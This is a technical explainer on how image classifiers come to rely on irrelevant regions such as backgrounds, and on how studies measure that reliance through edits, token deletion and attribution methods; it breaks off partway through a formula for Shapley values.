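# Reducing reliance on irrelevant image regions in image classifiers

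## How a classifier comes to depend on the wrong part of an image

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". The label with the highest score is the prediction. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from labelled examples. The label is usually a single word for the whole picture and does not show where the named thing is. A network trained to recognise an animal can therefore learn to rely on the scenery behind it.

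*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gathers several cases from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding one. Networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the field of a chest X-ray.

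A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it fails under distribution shift, a change between the training and test data. Many shortcuts lie in an irrelevant region, a part of the image that the person setting the task says should not decide the label. The object region, or foreground, shows the thing to be classified.

### The training loss

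During training the network converts its scores into probabilities, and each image incurs a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A waterbird that gets a probability of 0.6 for "waterbird" costs 0.51, and one that gets 0.9 costs 0.11. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

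$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of images, $\theta$ the parameters and $\ell$ the loss on one image. The formula has no term for where in the image the evidence lies. If water behind the bird raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9 on most waterbird pictures, the average loss falls, and training strengthens whatever parameters detect water. Pictures in which the water is misleading have the opposite effect, but there are few of them.

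### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which the strength of the shortcut is known exactly. They started with bird photographs labelled by species, each with a mask marking the bird's pixels. They grouped seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds". They then used the masks to cut out each bird and paste it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

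The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four counts but assign the 56 to landbirds on water, whereas Sagawa and colleagues give waterbirds on land as the smallest group.) By these counts, a classifier that ignored the picture and gave each label a probability equal to its overall share would have an average training loss of 0.54. One that used only the background could reduce the loss to 0.17 and label 95% of the training pictures correctly.

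Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from parameters already trained on ImageNet. After standard training, the network classified every training picture correctly. Its accuracy on test pictures was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst combination, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. The network had therefore fitted the rare training pictures without learning a rule that worked on new pictures of the same kind.

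In other runs in the study, a strong penalty on the size of the parameters kept the network from fitting every training picture. Standard training still got 97.6% of the training pictures right, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group, and worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3%. These errors add little to the average loss because the group is so small. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose just over one percentage point of average accuracy.

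Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Waterbirds learn what a waterbird looks like. They trained networks on versions of the dataset with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on the usual composite pictures and on the same kind of birds against plain grey.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
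|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background could tell the birds apart once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that, on Waterbirds, the score for a composite picture is close to the sum of the scores for the background alone and the bird alone. This suggests that the bird always contributes to the score, but the background outweighs it when the two conflict. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helps, since ImageNet contains many birds, though the same study reports similar results on other datasets without this pretraining.

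Researchers cannot always reliably recover information about the real object from a network that relies on a shortcut. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the real object. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. Even then, the researchers could recover information about the lower picture from the networks' internal features when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but recovery was much less reliable when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

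*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on data compression, for why classifiers learn the easy feature first. It treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels, where the description includes both a rule and the rule's errors. The rule "water means waterbird" is short, but describing its exceptions takes more space as the dataset grows, while the description of a more complex rule stays the same length. The theory therefore predicts that a network will switch from the shortcut to the complex feature once there is enough data to make the complex rule's total description shorter, and networks trained on a semi-synthetic benchmark did switch. If this explanation is right, more data of the same kind should not help against a shortcut with no exceptions.

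Gains over standard training can be compared only within one study and one version of the dataset, because the results for standard training vary widely. At a 95% correlation, Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8% for standard training, while Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues' results for standard training range from 6.7% to 63.7%, depending on how strongly they restrained the parameters and when they stopped training. Versions of the dataset also differ. *AIM* (2025) describes both a 95% and a 100% version in common use, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

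### Where the shortcut sits

Waterbirds has one kind of shortcut, a background. Three others are common, and what helps against one may be useless against another.

The simplest irrelevant cue is a small local mark such as a ruler, a sticker, a watermark or a hospital token. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) uses a minimal version, a three-pixel line in the upper left corner of 30% of the training pictures, red for one class and blue for the other. Anyone who knows about such a mark can crop it out or paint over it without changing the object.

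A background covers much of the image and varies from one image to the next. Replacing it requires an object mask for each image, and a poor mask cuts away part of the object or leaves some of the original background around it.

Context objects are things that often appear in an image with the object to be classified, such as a flower near a butterfly or a fisherman with a tench. Removing a context object leaves a hole, and filling it with plausible content generated by a model, which is called inpainting, can introduce artifacts. The context object may also overlap the object to be classified, as when a hand holding a fish covers part of it.

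Finally, a cue such as a colour cast, a lens distortion or the sharpness of a particular camera can spread over the whole image. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior* imitates this by adding a faint pattern of random noise over the whole picture, with a different pattern for each class. People hardly notice the noise. Cropping cannot remove such a cue because the pixels that carry it also show the object. A remedy therefore has to alter the whole image or add images in which the cue and the label do not occur together.

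These shortcuts differ in whether they are spatially separable, meaning that they occupy pixels that can be removed without altering the object. A corner mark is separable, but a colour cast is not because it also changes the object's pixels. Backgrounds and context objects are separable to the extent that the masks are accurate and the objects do not overlap.

Separability also depends on the network, because two networks can pick up different cues from the same images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looked for traces of a shortcut, the patient's sex, in networks trained on a set of chest X-rays. It compared attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. The maps for a ResNet-50 network pointed to a cue spread across the image, while those for an InceptionV3 network suggested a more local cue,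 partly in a corner. The paper's interpretation is tentative, but it is a reason to check the trained network as well as the images.

Medical images often contain several kinds of irrelevant cue at once. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* described a set of skin photographs from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly laid a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, the rulers were common in the cancer clinic's pictures. A network could learn to associate both the ruler and the camera with cancer, and both cues would be missing from a photograph taken on a patient's phone. Painting out the ruler would remove that cue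 but not the camera's effect, which is present in every pixel.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration use this example to explain G-AUDIT, a tool that inspects a dataset before training. *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026, following the 2025 preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image itself. An attribute is a dangerous shortcut only if it scores high on both.

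On ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, the year of collection and the original height and width of the image ranked highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42), but its utility was zero, so it could not help a network predict the label in this dataset. Age had some utility (0.035) but was hard to detect from the images (0.11). Drenkow and colleagues explain that image height, which has no obvious connection to cancer, can stand in for the camera or the clinic. They had resized and cropped all the images to one format before the audit, so some trace of the source must have survived in the pixels.

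By inserting an artificial attribute of controlled strength, they estimated that the area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, could fall by about 0.2 in the worst case, where a network fully exploits the cue. The seven attributes in their skin-lesion results do not include the ruler, so the ruler example only illustrates the risk, while the figures for height, width and year are measurements.

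### Deciding what is irrelevant

Whether a region is irrelevant depends on the task and cannot be determined from the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut, and got similar results.

Context can also be good evidence. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the images show a waterbird, but the share is 85% among images with water in the background and under 2% among those with land. If the bird is small or blurred and the test images come from the same source, a classifier that ignores the water loses useful information. A birdwatcher uses context in much the same way when judging that a distant shape on a lake is more likely to be a duck than a thrush.

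Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest how much average accuracy a classifier might lose by relying less on the background. Their method minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Compared with standard training after comparable tuning, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy, weighted as in the training set, from 97.0% to 93.5%. A milder correction, which draws the four groups equally often, reached 88.0% and 95.1%. The 3.5-point drop is only a rough guide to the effect of suppressing a background, because neither method edits pictures or singles out regions, and part of the drop may come from the way the training works. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. The background may be a perfectly good cue for a camera fixed on one lake, but an unreliable one for pictures taken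 anywhere.

Some shortcuts are not confined to one region of the image. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026) describes a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues, who tested networks that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of tumour tissue. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, another tumour feature, so a network can learn to predict the mutation from visible signs of the instability. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested networks within subgroups, such as only tumours with microsatellite instability. For certain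 tasks, according to the university, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assign by eye.

An object mask would help little here because the signs of the correlated biomarker are in the tumour tissue, where a pathologist would want the network to look. A map of the network's evidence could therefore look reasonable. Testing within subgroups exposed the problem. Region-based remedies depend on someone being able to identify the part of the image that should not count.

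When someone can identify the irrelevant regions, there are two main kinds of remedy. An attribution penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows when irrelevant regions receive attribution, meaning they contribute to the prediction. A training-image edit removes an object or replaces a background so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

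## Measuring how much a prediction depends on a region

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a region is to change only that region and record how the output changes. If a network detects a tennis racket in a photograph but not in a copy with the players hidden, the detection probably depended partly on the players. Comparing ordinary photographs with and without players is less conclusive, because the two sets may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket or the lighting. Editing a single photograph avoids that problem, but the result is an unusual input, and the network may react to the edit itself.

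### Ways to change a region

The simplest edit covers the region with a black or grey box. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They divided ImageNet pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked them out in stages. With half of each picture black, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seems to have been classifying the grid of black squares, which looks a little like a crossword.

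Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the old ones. Covering the patches that an attribution method ranked highest changed predictions about as fast as covering random patches, so they could not use the test to tell important regions from unimportant ones. They call this effect missingness bias. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias, but the retrained network may not rely on the same regions as the original.

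A mask that follows an object's outline preserves its shape, so a grey patch in the shape of a person still shows that a person was there. A rectangular mask hides the outline but also covers some of the surroundings.

Blurring is gentler, but it affects some materials more than others. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, count how often editing a named segment, such as "rock" or "grass", changes the predicted class. They point out that blurring can destroy the texture of fur but may barely change snow or still water. Blurring each segment in turn could therefore make a husky look more important than the snow around it, even if the network relies on the snow. Blurring may also fail to hide a watermark. Hinns and Martens recommend choosing the edit to suit the suspected shortcut.

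Adding random noise to a region often leaves its large shapes and colours visible. A noise test therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to damage in the region, which is not quite the same as how much the prediction would change if the region were removed.

Inpainting produces a more natural picture. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, cut objects out with hand-drawn masks, widened the masks slightly and inpainted the holes. The filling was poor for large objects, so they removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture. Tests of this kind therefore leave out the largest context objects. The filling can also preserve a shortcut. For example, replacing a boat on a lake with more water keeps the background that a classifier may be using to predict "boat".

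Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting artifacts do not explain their results. When a network was labelling every pixel in an image, removing an object affected only a few classes, whereas artifacts should have disturbed the labels after every removal. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from pixel labelling rather than image classification, and some kinds of object may leave worse artifacts than others.

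A background swap keeps the object and replaces everything around it, as in Waterbirds. Unlike a grey background, the new background can be typical of a different class, so that the object and the shortcut correspond to different labels. However, a pasted object may have visible edges or the wrong lighting, and an image generator that paints a new background may also alter the object.

### Dropping a transformer's tokens

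ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels and so needs a value at every position. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Because a transformer accepts a variable number of tokens, a tester can delete those that cover a region without replacing them.

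When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens from a transformer's input, the model kept most of its original predictions, even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. Deleting tokens largely avoids missingness bias, but the method only works for transformers.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned the idea into a diagnostic. Their transformers divide a picture into 196 tokens. They delete one token at a time and record the fall in the probability of the correct label:

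$$\delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the probability for the full picture, $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, and $\delta_k$ the influence of that token. They then compare influences outside and inside a rectangle drawn around the object. One score, A-TSI, divides the average influence outside by the average influence inside. The other, M-TSI, divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside:

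$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{out}} \delta_k}{\max_{k \in \text{in}} \delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the rectangle. M-TSI suits small local marks, and it picked out watermarks on some ImageNet pictures.

Kang and colleagues tested three transformers with the same architecture but different training. On 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 after supervised training, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE are methods that first train a network without labels. On 12,458 pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were 0.94 for supervised training, 0.83 for DINO and 0.84 for MAE.

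These higher values suggest that mistakes are associated with evidence from outside the object, but most of the difference comes from small objects. When the rectangle covered at most 40 tokens, the supervised network's average score was 0.88 on correctly classified pictures and 1.63 on misclassified ones. When it covered more than 120, the average was lower on the misclassified pictures, at 0.39 compared with 0.51. A small rectangle also leaves far more tokens outside it, so the maximum over those tokens is more likely to be large. Some of the highest scores came from pictures of ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars, which may fill only about one token.

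Deleting one token at a time can also miss a prediction's dependence on the background. If water fills a hundred tokens, ninety-nine still show water after any one is deleted, so each token's influence may be close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out interactions between tokens and that they have not validated the scores against known shortcuts.

### Counting changes after an object is removed

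For context objects, the simplest measure is the rate at which a prediction changes when the context object disappears. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, calculate it on the set $B$ of pictures that contain both the object to be classified and the context object:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x_{-s})\right]$$

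The function $f$ gives the predicted label, $x_{-s}$ is the picture with the context object hidden, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One test used a ResNet-18 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with masks for 80 kinds of object. Hiding the people in pictures of people with tennis rackets changed the racket prediction 63% of the time.

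Of about 2,700 pairs of objects, 29 had a change rate of at least 40%. Counting how often objects appear together would not have singled out some of these pairs. For example, people were no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in the whole collection (54% in both), yet the network used them to detect toothbrushes. Plumb and colleagues also built small training sets in which they controlled how often two objects appeared together. For five of thirteen pairs, the network largely ignored even a very strong link. Counting objects in the data therefore cannot replace testing the trained network.

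The change rate depends on the threshold for a prediction. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.51 does not count, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. Shetty and colleagues avoid the threshold by comparing scores. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score for class $c$ on picture $I$, and let $I - c$ be the picture with the object of class $c$ removed. A picture that still contains a keyboard should score at least as high for "keyboard" as one from which the keyboard has gone, whatever else is missing:

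$$S_c(I - c') \geq S_c(I - c) \quad \text{for every context object } c'$$

The two violation rates count failures of this inequality among pictures that contain $c$. $V^{\min}$ uses the lowest score after any single context object has gone, and $V^{\text{mean}}$ uses the average of those scores:

$$V^{\min}(c) = \frac{\sum_I \mathbf{1}\left[\min_{c'} S_c(I-c') < S_c(I-c)\right]}{\sum_I \mathbf{1}\left[c \in I\right]}$$

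$$V^{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{\sum_I \mathbf{1}\left[\text{mean}_{c'}\, S_c(I-c') < S_c(I-c)\right]}{\sum_I \mathbf{1}\left[c \in I\right]}$$

Suppose the network gives a picture a score of 3 for "keyboard" when the keyboard is removed, and scores of 1, 5 and 6 when the monitor, the cup and the book are removed in turn. The picture counts towards $V^{\min}$ because the lowest of those three scores, 1, is below 3, but it does not count towards $V^{\text{mean}}$ because their average, 4, is above 3. In one real picture, the network gave "keyboard" a score of 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but only 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed.

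For a network with otherwise good accuracy, $V^{\min}$ averaged 34% and $V^{\text{mean}}$ 24% over the COCO classes. For the computer mouse, $V^{\min}$ was 95%, although the network had an average precision of 0.88 on mice. (Average precision measures how well the scores rank pictures with the object above pictures without it, and 1 is perfect.) Ordinary test results did not reveal the problem because most test pictures of a mouse also show the usual desk.

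Both sides of the inequality use inpainted pictures, so some of the effect of inpainting should cancel out. The rates are still biased, because a picture with many context objects has more chances to fail the $V^{\min}$ test. A failure also shows only that the scores are in the wrong order, not that the network would give the wrong label.

### Measures based on groups of pictures

Worst-group accuracy, which the previous section used for Waterbirds, needs no edit at test time. With $g$ standing for a combination of label and shortcut, its formula is:

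$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid x \in g\right]$$

Measuring accuracy separately for each group requires a shortcut label for every test picture and enough pictures in the rarest group. It also does not show why a group scores poorly, which might be because its objects are small or partly hidden.

Plumb and colleagues instead compare accuracy between particular groups of pictures. For rackets and people, the four groups are pictures with both, with only a racket, with only a person, and with neither. The recall gap is the accuracy on pictures with both minus the accuracy on pictures with only a racket, and it measures how much worse the network is at finding the object without its usual context. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on pictures with neither minus the accuracy on pictures with only a person, and it measures how much more often the network detects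 an absent object because the context is present.

The network detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without, a recall gap of 45.4 points. The hallucination gap was only 0.5 points, since the network was right on 99.5% of the pictures with people but no racket. But that group is very large. In COCO, 54% of pictures contain a person and 3% contain a racket, and 99% of the racket pictures also contain a person. By these rounded figures, the network would make about 670 mistakes in 100,000 pictures:

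- It would miss about 400 rackets in pictures with people.
- It would report about 255 rackets that are not there, all in pictures with people.
- It would miss fewer than 20 rackets in pictures without people.

Plumb and colleagues likewise attribute roughly 40% of the errors to pictures with people but no racket. The gap in recall between racket pictures with and without people is large, but it accounts for under 3% of the errors in this estimate because rackets rarely appear without people in COCO. If half of all racket pictures had no people, the same network would find only about 64% of the rackets.

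Plumb and colleagues calculate both gaps on natural photographs only. Some of the training methods they compare add edited pictures to the training set, and a network can learn the artifacts of those edits. If every training picture with a grey box also contained a racket, for example, the box would become a new shortcut. A network trained on grey boxes could also do well on test pictures with grey boxes without relying less on people in ordinary photographs.

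Natural pictures of the rarest combinations are scarce, so Plumb and colleagues searched the web until each group had at least 30. In a group of 30, a single mistake changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. Rackets photographed alone may also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the missing player. The 63% change rate avoids this problem because it compares each picture with an edited copy of itself, but it was measured with grey boxes and a convolutional network, so the boxes themselves may have caused some of the changes. Both measurements suggest reliance on people, and because their weaknesses differ, together they are much stronger evidence than either would be alone.

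A gap can also shrink because the network gets worse. If its accuracy on rackets with people fell to 41.2%, the recall gap would be zero. Each group's accuracy therefore needs to appear beside the gap.

Another measure subtracts shortcut-only accuracy from foreground-only accuracy. Foreground-only images show just the labeled object, while shortcut-only images show just the background or context object. Each image keeps the label of the original it was made from. A network with 90% foreground-only accuracy and 60% shortcut-only accuracy has a difference of 30 points.

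The original pictures must keep the link between shortcut and label. In a test set with two equally common labels and no such link, a network's expected score on the shortcut alone is 50%, however strongly the network relies on the shortcut. The difference also doesn't show which cue a network follows when the two conflict. For example, the Waterbirds network trained on a perfect link between bird and background recognised birds on grey but still got most of its worst group of composites wrong.

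### Noise in the foreground and background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used noise to compare many networks of the early 2020s. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with masks for the whole object and for 18 attributes such as wheels and beaks. With $m$ equal to 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ a picture of random noise, they made two versions of each test picture $x$:

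$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1-m))$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and clip keeps the values within the valid range. If $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$ are the accuracies with noise on the foreground and the background, and $\bar{a}$ is their mean, relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

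A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, so RFS can be compared across networks that differ in overall noise tolerance. Accuracies of 90% with background noise and 70% with object noise give an RFS of 0.5, because a mean of 80% allows a gap of at most 40 points. Accuracies of 60% and 40% have the same 20-point gap but give an RFS of 0.2.

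On average, the networks were more sensitive to the foreground than to the background. ResNets trained adversarially, on inputs with small, deliberately misleading changes, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, since earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such changes. As the noise grew stronger, transformers became relatively more sensitive to the foreground, while ResNets stayed about the same. Sensitivity also varied by class. On pictures of ships, several networks were often more sensitive to the background than to the object, and attribution maps for some of those pictures highlighted water and coastline.

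In a separate test with grey backgrounds, the transformers kept most of their accuracy, while the adversarially trained ResNets and those trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, lost the most. Missingness bias complicates this comparison because a convolutional network may react to the large grey area itself as well as to the loss of the background.

### Does a fall in accuracy show reliance on the background?

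CLIP models learn from pictures paired with text. To classify a picture, a CLIP model turns the picture and each candidate label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. CounterAnimals is a test set of animal photographs with an "easy" part and a "hard" part. The hard part is meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds. People often take lower accuracy on the hard part to show that a model relies on backgrounds.

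In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that reading. An animal in the hard part may also be in a different pose, partly hidden or easy to confuse with a similar species. A correct answer also does not prove that the network used the animal. In one picture of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, CLIP got the label right by relying on the water.

To separate these cases, they developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). It groups a transformer's patches into clusters with similar content, then blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer, so that the network cannot draw on those patches. The importance of cluster $k$ is the fall in similarity between picture and label:

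$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k$$

where $s$ is the similarity with all patches available and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked. Blocking a whole cluster removes all the patches assigned to it at once, so CCI is less likely than single-token deletion to miss a large background. Agarwal and colleagues apply CCI to the label that the network predicted and compare the resulting map with object masks produced by another model. If the evidence for a wrong label lies mainly in the background, they count the error as background-driven.

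CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the mistakes on the easy pictures and 7.26% on the hard ones, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures in each group. This increase accounts for only about a tenth of the gap in accuracy. Confusion between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimals.

The COVAR dataset contains 33,000 pictures in which an image-editing model has placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 kinds of background. Further versions that change the object's scale, viewpoint, orientation or position bring the total to 396,000 pictures. Changing the background lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost zero for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

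These results also show a limit of CCI. The edit was supposed to change only the background, but background-driven errors made up 15.6% of that model's mistakes on the changed backgrounds, or about 7.5% of all the pictures. Even if the model had made no such errors on the originals, they would explain less than a third of the fall in accuracy.

The editing model may have damaged some objects, or the familiar background may have been supporting the correct label. Without that support, the network might choose a similar animal from the object's own features, and CCI would count the mistake as driven by the foreground. CCI locates the evidence for the wrong answer, while a background swap also captures the loss of evidence for the right one. A low count of background-driven errors therefore does not rule out reliance on the background, though Agarwal and colleagues are right that a fall in accuracy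 does not prove it.

They tested 18 models from the CLIP family and the related SigLIP family. For seven of these models, the table shows background-driven errors as a share of all errors and as a share of all pictures. They report the first share, and the second is calculated here from their reported accuracies. In the model names, B, SO, H and bigG indicate model size, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

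| Model and training data | New background: share of errors | New background: share of pictures | Rescaled object: share of errors | Rescaled object: share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 14.0% | 7.3% | 38.2% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 15.6% | 7.5% | 33.9% | 25.4% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 23.6% | 10.4% | 50.7% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% | 22.2% |
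| ViT-SO-SigLIP2/14, WebLI | 25.3% | 9.3% | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 17.8% | 6.8% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 15.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% | 18.5% |

Every model made far more background-driven errors when the object's scale changed as well. A smaller object provides less evidence, so a network that combines object and context relies more on the context. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that model size alone does not prevent this, and the very large ViT-bigG does about as well as the much smaller ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B. They also recommend smaller patches, which helped greatly among the models trained on DataComp-1B, but OpenAI's two base-size models performed nearly the same on new backgrounds.

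The study tests only models available in 2025 that match pictures to text, so it doesn't show whether later vision-language models, or models that write free-form answers about a picture, rely on backgrounds to the same extent.

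## Splitting a prediction into contributions from image regions

Editing a chosen region of an image and rerunning the network measures that region's effect. Given one unedited image, an attribution method assigns every pixel or region a number for its contribution to one label's score, so users don't need to suspect a particular region beforehand. Attribution methods differ in what they count as a contribution, and a network with two inputs can illustrate why.

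Suppose a network's score for "waterbird" is

$$f(a, b) = a + b + 2ab$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly the object region looks like a waterbird, and $b$ how strongly the background looks like water. Both equal 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a plain grey image. The picture scores 4 and the baseline 0. The bird alone would score 1, and so would the water alone. The other 2 points are an interaction, because they appear only when both are present.

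### Gradients

The input gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map usually shows the absolute value of this number at each pixel. In the example, the gradient for the bird is $1 + 2b$, which is 3 with water in the picture and 1 without it. A gradient only describes very small changes, so if a feature's effect on the score has levelled off, its gradient is zero, even though removing the feature would lower the score.

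Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses 64 copies.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

$$c_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear score with no constant term, these products add up to the score. In the example, they are 3 and 3, which add up to 6 instead of the score of 4 because each product includes the whole interaction.

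Integrated gradients fixes the total. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

Each small step along the line changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the pixel's change. Integrated gradients adds up these changes separately for each pixel, so the contributions must sum to the difference in score between picture and baseline:

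$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

At a fraction $t$ of the way, both inputs in the example equal $t$ and the gradient for the bird is $1 + 2t$. This gradient rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, so the bird gets 2 and the water gets 2. In practice, a computer approximates the integral, and Dembinsky and colleagues use 64 steps.

The result depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline gets a contribution of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, a black mark in the corner of an X-ray would therefore get a contribution of zero even if the network relied on it completely.

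### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion hides a region $R$ and records the fall in the score:

$$O_R = f(x) - f(x_{-R})$$

Hiding either the bird or the water reduces the score from 4 to 1, because removing either one removes the interaction. Each therefore gets 3, and the total is again 6. To produce a map, Dembinsky and colleagues slide a 12-by-12-pixel square across the picture in steps of 8 pixels and average the results where squares overlap.

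Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. They add the regions to the baseline one at a time and average each region's effect over all possible orders. For $n$ regions, with $N$ the set of all regions and $v(S)$ the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the formula is

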